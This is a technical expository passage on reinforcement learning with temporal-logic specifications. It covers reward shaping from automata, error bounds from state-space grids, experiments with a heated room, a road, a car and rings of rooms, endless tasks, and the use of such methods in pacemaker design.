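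Ng and colleagues also tested a potential based on subgoals, in an experiment where a simulated agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many flags the agent already had. The 2020 method gets a similar count from the automaton, so nobody has to design it for each task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies potentials on automaton states as ordinary fixed shaping on an enlarged state space, which means the 1999 theory applies to them.

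Why, then, does $\kappa$ need a limit? The shaped reward does have the required form. It equals the plain reward plus a potential difference, if $\Phi$ is 0 in the accepting state and $P(d)$ everywhere else. The difficulty is in how the episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the rewards of an episode of $N$ steps and gets

$$\text{shaped total} = \text{original total} + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

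The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the episode ends, and therefore on the actions. In his example, one end state gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while another gives no reward and has potential 1000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 110 and 1000, so the learner prefers the state that gives no reward. His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The undiscounted version of the 1999 theorem already had a similar condition, since it assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state with potential zero.

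The 2020 shaping breaks this rule for failed runs, which in the example above end with a potential of $-\kappa/2$ at C or $+\kappa/2$ after A. If the interpreter reset the potential to zero at the end of every episode, every failed run would have a total reward of 0, every successful run would have a total reward of 1, and any $\kappa$ would be safe.

The drawback of this rule is that a robot that touches C before reaching A would no longer lose anything. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, studied a harsher case, in which a simulated agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap. Their potential was the negative distance to the goal, so resetting it to zero raised it and gave the agent a bonus for stepping into the lava. Halfway along the route, the bonus was about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonus cancels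 out over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy. But when the potential used straight-line distance, the agent died in the lava more than twice as often early in training as it did without shaping, and it didn't learn measurably faster. Using the distance along the open path did speed up learning.

There is another way out, and the 2020 paper already contains what it needs. Its automaton for a task with a time limit also counts the steps, so a run that has reached only A when time is up has no path to acceptance left, and its distance jumps to $d_{\max}$. Every failed run then ends with the same potential, and a policy with success probability $p$ has the shaped value

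$$p + (1-p)\,P(d_{\max}).$$

This always increases with $p$, because $P(d_{\max})$ is never positive. In the example with $\kappa = 0.4$, policy 2 would drop to 0.856 and policy 1 would stay at 0.880. So with a step-counting automaton, any positive $\kappa$ preserves the order, as long as the interpreter makes the final deduction before the episode ends. The limit on $\kappa$ matters when a programmer uses the smaller automaton without the step count and cuts episodes off. Tasks without a time limit have no final step at which to make this deduction. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) develops a different kind of shaping for them.

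### Results for the room and the road

For both small examples, Lavaei and colleagues ran Q-learning for one million episodes on each of five grids. They compared the learned value of the starting state with the best success probability on the same finite MDP, which they computed by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.

| Grid size | Room: learned | Room: best | Road: learned | Road: best |
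| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.9698 | 0.9753 | 0.9856 | 0.9995 |
| 0.02 | 0.9745 | 0.9753 | 0.9975 | 0.9995 |
| 0.05 | 0.9543 | 0.9753 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1 | 0.9779 | 0.9754 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| 0.2 | 0.9732 | 0.9743 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

All the learned values are within about 0.02 of the best. On the road, the finest grid has the lowest learned value, although it has the strongest guarantee. Lavaei et al. explain that a fixed number of episodes is more effective on a coarse grid. At a grid size of 0.01, the road has 2,000 cells, so with two actions and ten steps the learner has to learn about 40,000 values. Ten million steps give each value about 250 updates on average. At a grid size of 0.2, there are only 2,000 values, with about 5,000 updates each.

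This fits the road results well, but not the room results. The room's worst result, 0.9543, comes from the middle grid, which has a fifth as many cells as the finest one. Lavaei and his co-authors give one number per grid, so readers cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the grid and how much from chance in a single training run.

Three of the learned values are higher than the best possible probability. This is possible because they are the learner's own estimates (Q-values), not measurements from running the finished policy. Two things can push such estimates up. One is the maximum in the update rule. If two heater settings both have a true value of 0.97 and the current estimates are 0.965 and 0.975, the rule uses 0.975, which carries the error into the estimate for the previous time step. The other is a step size that stops shrinking. In the 2022 follow-up, for example, the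 step size for the room experiment fell only from 0.04 to 0.02. At 0.02, the latest hundred updates make up 87% of an estimate's weight, so it keeps fluctuating however long the training lasts.

Estimates can also be too low, particularly if they start at zero and get few updates, so a policy with an estimate of 0.9543 might actually succeed 97% of the time. The policies do seem to improve with training. Lavaei and colleagues plot the room's policy after 100,000 and after eight million episodes, and report that it converges towards the best one.

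For a user without the equations, who sees only the learned column, this matters more than the small differences in the table suggest. On the finest road grid, the learned value is 0.0139 below the best, nearly as much as the error bound of 0.0160 for that grid, and the asymptotic theorem doesn't cover this shortfall. The user can check the learned policy by freezing it and running it many times. The 2022 paper used a million simulated runs per policy, enough to estimate a success probability near 0.975 to within about 0.0003. This check doesn't depend on the Lipschitz constant or on whether learning has converged, but it doesn't show how much better another policy would have been.

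The 2022 paper also addresses slow learning on fine grids. Its method trains on a coarse grid first, copies each learned value to the nearest cells of a finer grid, and continues training there, repeating this until it reaches the desired grid size. Q-learning converges from any starting values, so the guarantee still holds as long as the refinement eventually stops. The paper reports that training becomes much faster.

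### The car

The last experiment in the 2020 paper is much harder. A BMW 320i is driving on a two-lane highway when an accident happens ahead in its lane, and the controller has to steer around the obstacle. The model has seven state variables: two for position, and one each for steering angle, speed, heading, rate of turning and sideways slip. The controller sets two inputs, which act on the steering angle and the speed. The stretch of road is 50 metres long and 6 wide, and the car is 4.5 metres long and 1.6 wide.

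A table of values is unworkable here, so Lavaei and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a learning method for continuous actions. DDPG trains two neural networks: one estimates the future reward of an action in a given state, much as the Q-table does, and the other outputs an action. Training adjusts the second network so that its actions have higher estimated future reward.

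With shaping, DDPG learned a working controller in under 5,000 episodes, whereas it had no success in 10,000 episodes without it. The authors then simulated the controller 100 times, from different starting positions and at starting speeds between 16 and 18 metres per second, and plotted the paths.

None of the guarantees cover this controller, because DDPG has no convergence proof, as the authors say, and doesn't use the grid used to calculate $\varepsilon$. A grid would hardly have helped, since the model updates every millisecond. A 50-metre drive therefore takes about 3,000 steps, and the factor $T$ in the error bound would be 300 times as large as in the room example. The authors also give no success probability for the car. Even if all 100 simulated runs avoided the obstacle, that would only establish, with 95% confidence, a success probability above about 97%.

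The noise in the printed model is also puzzling. At every update, the model adds a random number multiplied by 0.5 to each variable. If these numbers are standard normal, as the error bounds for the room and the road assume, the steering angle would typically jump by half a radian every millisecond, although its permitted range is only ±0.18 radians. The noise in the simulations was presumably much weaker, and the difficulty of the task depends on how much weaker it was.

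The paper also doesn't specify what shaping was used. The simplest formula for this task is "no collision until the car has passed the obstacle". Its automaton has three states: driving, passed and crashed. The distance to acceptance stays at 1 until the car passes the obstacle or crashes, so the shaping formula would give no reward during the drive, and its only effect would be a penalty of $\kappa$ for crashing. Lavaei and colleagues may have split the road into stages, which would give the automaton more states, or used a potential that depends on the car's position. Without that detail, the experiment is good evidence that shaping can make learning succeed where it otherwise fails, but weaker evidence for the automaton-based formula itself.

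## Extending the method to networks, endless tasks and medical devices

The 2020 method cannot handle a whole building at once, because the number of cells grows too fast with the number of state variables. In 2022 Lavaei and colleagues, joined by Mateo Perez and Milad Kazemi, proposed learning a controller for each room separately. Their main example is a ring of 20 rooms, each of which has its own heater and exchanges a little heat with the rooms on either side. Every room has to stay between 17 and 18 °C for 45 minutes (five time steps).

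### Neighbours as opponents

A room's next temperature depends on its neighbours' temperatures, so its controller has to account for them. Lavaei and colleagues treat the task as a game. The controller picks a heater setting, and an imaginary opponent who sees that setting then picks the neighbours' temperatures, anywhere in the band, to try to push the room out of it. A controller that does well against this opponent does at least as well next to real rooms, as long as those rooms also stay in the band.

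The learner plays both sides, using an algorithm called minimax Q-learning. It updates its table as ordinary Q-learning does, except that the value of the next state is the largest table entry if the controller moves next and the smallest if the opponent does. Michael Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that this converges on finite games. The neighbours' temperatures need a grid too, with grid size $\mu$, which adds a term to the error bound for a single room:

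$$\varepsilon = T\,\mathscr{L}\,(\delta\,\mathscr{H}_x + \mu\,\mathscr{H}_w)$$

Here $\mathscr{H}_x$ is the Lipschitz constant for the room's own temperature and $\mathscr{H}_w$ the one for its neighbours' temperatures.

Let $p_i$ be the success probability of room $i$ against the worst opponent, computed on the grid. For $N$ rooms, the 2022 paper proves that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{all rooms succeed}) \;\geq\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+\varepsilon)^N - (1-\varepsilon)^N\right].$$

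The probabilities multiply because the random disturbances in different rooms are independent. For small $\varepsilon$, the subtracted term is close to $N\varepsilon$.

In the experiment, $p_i$ is 0.999943 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0048. The product is $0.999943^{20} \approx 0.9989$ and the subtracted term is about $20 \times 0.0048 \approx 0.096$, so the whole ring is guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 0.9026. In a million simulated runs, the ring succeeded with probability 0.9989, almost exactly the product. The grid therefore accounts for practically all of the gap between guarantee and simulation, and the pessimistic assumption about the neighbours barely lowers the guarantee.

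That is partly because neighbouring rooms have little effect on each other in this example. Each neighbour contributes 0.1% of its temperature to the next reading, so the opponent can shift a room by at most 0.002 °C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. A room's current temperature also has little effect on its next one. With the heater fixed at 1.1875, one of the six available settings, the next temperature averages about 17.52 °C from anywhere in the band. Assuming standard normal noise, a building with every heater left at that setting would succeed with probability about 0.9999 and fail roughly a tenth as often as one using the learned controllers. The experiment shows that the computation works at this scale on an easy control problem.

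The game for one room has 630,000 combinations of time step, state and input, and training took about five minutes. By contrast, Lavaei and colleagues estimate that a single controller for all 20 rooms, with the same total grid error, would involve about $2.2 \times 10^{35}$ combinations. But the subtracted term still grows with the network. With 200 rooms on the same grids it would exceed 1, so the guaranteed probability would fall below zero. The guarantee also differs from the one in the 2020 paper because it sets a minimum success probability for the learned controllers without bounding how much better the best controller for the whole building would be.

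The second experiment, a ring road of seven cells, has much stronger coupling, since 45% of the cars in a cell move to the next at each step. Each cell must stay below 20 cars for two steps (36 seconds). The guaranteed probability of success is 0.932, and the simulated probability is 0.999999.

This experiment also shows a weakness in the model-free version of the guarantee. The figure of 0.932 assumes the strongest possible opponent, which was computed from the road's equations. Estimating $p_i$ from a million sampled runs, without the equations, gave 0.9989 instead of 0.9968 and raised the guarantee to 0.946, probably because the opponent in those runs was weaker than the strongest one. A user without the equations would therefore get a lower bound that is too high.

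### Tasks without an end

The grid bound gives no guarantee for tasks that go on forever, because $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of steps $T$. In the single room of the 2020 paper, on the finest grid, each step adds 0.0247, so the bound passes 1 at step 41. A tighter bound would not be enough, because the finite MDP itself can be wrong about an endless task. For example, a room without noise might warm by 0.001 °C per step, on a grid with cells 0.01 °C wide. The finite MDP starts each step at a cell's midpoint and rounds the result back to the same midpoint, so it stays in the temperature band forever, even though the real room eventually gets too hot.

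If the disturbance is normally distributed, it will eventually be large enough to push the room's temperature out of its band, whatever the controller does. A task that requires the temperature to stay in the band forever therefore has zero probability of success, but one that requires it always to return can still succeed with probability 1.

For finite MDPs, Hahn and colleagues had found a way to reward endless tasks by turning them into the task of reaching an extra state, the sink. They translate the requirement into a Büchi automaton, so a successful run makes infinitely many accepting steps. After each accepting step, the run ends in the sink with probability $1-\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues. The learner receives a reward of 1 for reaching the sink. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches the sink with certainty, and a run with only $n$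 of them reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^n$.

One example is the robot that must keep returning to its charger. Under policy 1, the robot returns forever with probability 0.8 and otherwise never reaches the charger. Under policy 2, the robot visits it 20 times and then breaks down.

| | True success probability | Chance of reaching the sink, $\zeta = 0.9$ | Chance of reaching the sink, $\zeta = 0.999$ |
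| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | 0.878 | 0.020 |

With $\zeta = 0.9$ the learner would pick the policy that always fails. On a finite MDP, every $\zeta$ close enough to 1 gives the right choice, but how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

The type of automaton also matters. No single moment shows that the robot has met the requirement "eventually stay at the goal forever", so a Büchi automaton has to guess when the final stay has begun, and it stops accepting if the robot leaves again. Hahn and colleagues use limit-deterministic automata, which make all their guesses before the first accepting step. In the product MDP, guessing becomes an extra action for the learner. The Rabin automata that Sadigh and colleagues had used need no guesses, but they also have steps that a successful run may take only finitely often,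 and turning those steps into penalties could mislead the learner.

### Continuous states without a grid

Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the sink construction directly to continuous states. They need neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant. For a given policy, let $p$ be the probability of infinitely many accepting steps and $p_\zeta$ the probability of reaching the sink. They prove that

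$$p_\zeta - (1-\zeta)\,E \;\leq\; p \;\leq\; p_\zeta$$

where $E$ is the expected number of accepting steps among runs that make only finitely many. The left side follows from the fact that $1-\zeta^n$ is at most $n(1-\zeta)$.

The extra assumption is that $E$ has a finite upper limit over all policies. The error then shrinks at least in proportion to $1-\zeta$. Kazemi and Soudjani note that finite MDPs always satisfy the assumption and that infinite ones may not. Their counterexample has states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and starts in state 2. From state $n$, the system either falls back to state 1 and stays there forever, with probability $1/n$, or moves up to $n+1$. All states from 3 upwards are accepting. The system is certain to fall back eventually, so the true success probability is 0, but the expected number of accepting steps before the fall is infinite.

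The probability of reaching the sink still goes to 0 here, only more slowly. It is about 0.0059 for $\zeta = 0.999$ and 0.00082 for $\zeta = 0.9999$, or 5.9 and 8.2 times $1-\zeta$, and this ratio keeps growing. (The printed formula gives 0.0069 for the first case, because it also counts the starting state as accepting.)

$E$ cannot be computed without a model, so Kazemi and Soudjani get a usable lower bound by applying the construction to the negated requirement. The sink probability is then at least the probability of failure, so 1 minus the sink probability is at most the probability of success.

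They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and the controller can push left or right with a fixed force. The cart has to reach the region between 0.4 and 1 metre from the centre, while always staying within 1 metre of the centre and keeping the pole within 12 degrees of upright. Training directly on this requirement had not converged after 24 hours. They then started with a target region that covered the whole track and shrank it in two stages, keeping the trained neural networks each time. This took 44 minutes and gave a lower bound of 0.9526. In 50,000 simulated runs, every cart reached the target, and 515 runs, about 1%, broke either the position limit or the angle limit.

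The bound of 0.9526 can't be right for the endless requirement. The model has normally distributed disturbances, so one will eventually topple the pole, and the true probability of keeping it upright forever is zero. The bound presumably applies to the training episodes, which lasted 500 steps. It also comes from a neural network's estimate, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of that estimate. A second test avoids the first problem because its task has an end. A boat with six state variables has to cross a river with a strong current and land at a quay. The learned lower bound there was 0.9810, and all 50,000 simulated boats arrived.

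### Learning without restarts

The methods so far train in episodes, after which the system returns to a starting state. A machine in continuous operation often can't do that. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, therefore let the learner train in one uninterrupted run and maximise the average reward per step. Somenzi, Soudjani and Trivedi are among the authors. The learner receives 1 for each accepting step and keeps a running estimate $\bar r$ of the average. The error that drives its updates is

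$$r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

This works only for requirements that no finite beginning can spoil, such as "keep returning to the charger". It excludes "never enter the trap", since one mistake during training would permanently violate that requirement. The MDP must also be communicating, meaning that from every state some policy can reach every other state.

Even then the automaton can get stuck. For the requirement "eventually the lamp stays on forever, or eventually it stays off forever", an automaton that has taken the "on" branch cannot move to the "off" branch, although the lamp can still be switched off. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton, but not the physical system, to its initial state, and they penalize each use of it. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy resets only finitely often and satisfies the requirement with probability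 1 whenever that is possible. As with $\zeta$, the threshold depends on the unknown MDP.

They compared this with two episodic methods, including that of Hahn and colleagues, on benchmarks with up to 2,592 states. In tests without restarts, they tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method and benchmark. The older methods never succeeded on many benchmarks, while the new one reached probability 1 with some combinations on every benchmark. Training times were comparable when the older methods could use restarts.

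The same paper handles a second objective, such as earning as much reward as possible while meeting the requirement. A robot that earns a reward of 1 per step in the workshop but must keep returning to its charger can work for $k$ steps between visits, for an average reward of $k/(k+2)$ per step. The average can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing a large enough $k$, but reaching 1 would require ever longer stays and unlimited memory.

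All these theorems concern finite MDPs. The authors extend some of them to MDPs with states that the system eventually leaves for good, but not to MDPs with continuous states.

### Guarantees as of 2026

Some algorithms for finite MDPs with ordinary rewards have probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees. After a number of samples that the user can compute in advance, the policy is within a chosen margin of the best, with a chosen confidence. No algorithm can guarantee this for general temporal logic without extra knowledge. Suppose a robot has a hidden one-in-a-billion chance of falling into a pit on each trip to its charger. This hardly matters over a thousand trips, but in an endless task it lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0, and no fixed number of test trips can rule out such a risk. If the user knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01,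 then 500 safe trips are already strong evidence that there is no pit.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, turn this observation into an algorithm for tasks of the form "reach the target at some point". In stage $k$ it guesses that the smallest transition probability is at least $1/2^k$ and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that guess, with the margin and allowed failure probability also set to $1/2^k$. Eventually the guess becomes correct and the margin drops below the gap between the best and second-best policy values. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy the algorithm outputs from some stage on is exactly optimal. The user cannot tell when that stage has been reached, because it depends on the same unknown quantities.

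Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, so it isn't model-free. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, removed that step. They use Q-learning without a discount and prove that it converges to the best policy on finite MDPs in which no policy can avoid an end state forever. The proof uses the expected time until the run ends in place of a discount factor. The time-limited tasks of the 2020 paper satisfy this condition because the step counter ends every run. Merging each region where the system could stay forever into a single state brings other finite MDPs into this form, but this requires knowing where those regions are.

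Reaching a target is central to all omega-regular objectives, so these results also matter for endless tasks. The translation is still a practical obstacle. Chang and Bansal point out that no fixed choice of a parameter like $\zeta$ can be certified in advance. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, makes a similar criticism of earlier temporal-logic learning methods with optimality guarantees and adds that they need very many samples.

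For continuous states, recent work has extended learning methods more than the proofs about them. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train neural networks to control a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and a spacecraft with unknown dynamics. Their requirements contain explicit time intervals, such as "reach the goal between seconds 10 and 20". They first construct a tube, a region that moves and changes shape over time, such that any run that stays inside it meets the requirement. The reward increases with the system's distance from the tube's wall. Their lemma covers runs that stay inside the tube, but not how often the learned controller keeps the system there.

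None of these papers gives a bound for continuous states and endless tasks that applies to the policy a learner has produced after finitely many samples. The 2020 paper has a bound for continuous states, but it holds only for tasks with a time limit and only as the amount of training goes to infinity. Kazemi and Soudjani drop the time limit, but their assumption about $E$ is hard to check without a model, and their neural networks have no proof of convergence.

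### Pacemakers and the limits of a specification

A pacemaker has an endless task with strict timing. It must trigger a heartbeat when the heart fails to produce one in time, and do nothing when the heart beats by itself. Trivedi lists pacemaker design among his recent projects, with papers at the real-time systems conference RTSS in 2021 and the AI conference AAAI in 2023. He describes the work as developing reinforcement learning algorithms that start from formal safety requirements instead of handwritten rewards. This is design research, and it is not evidence that a learned pacemaker is safe for patients.

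On his research page, Trivedi presents this as part of a broader aim to let people state their goals, constraints and expectations to AI systems in a precise, transparent and verifiable form. He contrasts this aim with the industry's efforts to build artificial general intelligence. His examples of systems that need such statements include self-driving cars that decide when to brake and software that predicts whether someone will reoffend.

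A requirement can be precise and still leave out something important. In the 2022 paper, the ring road only has to stay below 20 cars per cell, so traffic lights that are always red would meet the requirement, although no car could enter. A pacemaker that only had to prevent long pauses could meet its requirement by pacing constantly, even when the heart is beating normally. An engineer can add the missing condition only after noticing that it is missing, and the proof can't reveal the omission because it starts from the stated requirement.

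The theorems' guarantees also depend on the system being an MDP whose transition probabilities don't change over time. A heart responds differently during exercise, after a new drug or as a disease progresses, so this assumption fails unless the state includes these influences. A pacemaker controller also can't learn by trial and error on a patient, so it would have to learn on a simulated heart. Any guarantee would then apply to the simulation, and someone would still have to show that the patient's heart behaves like the simulated one.
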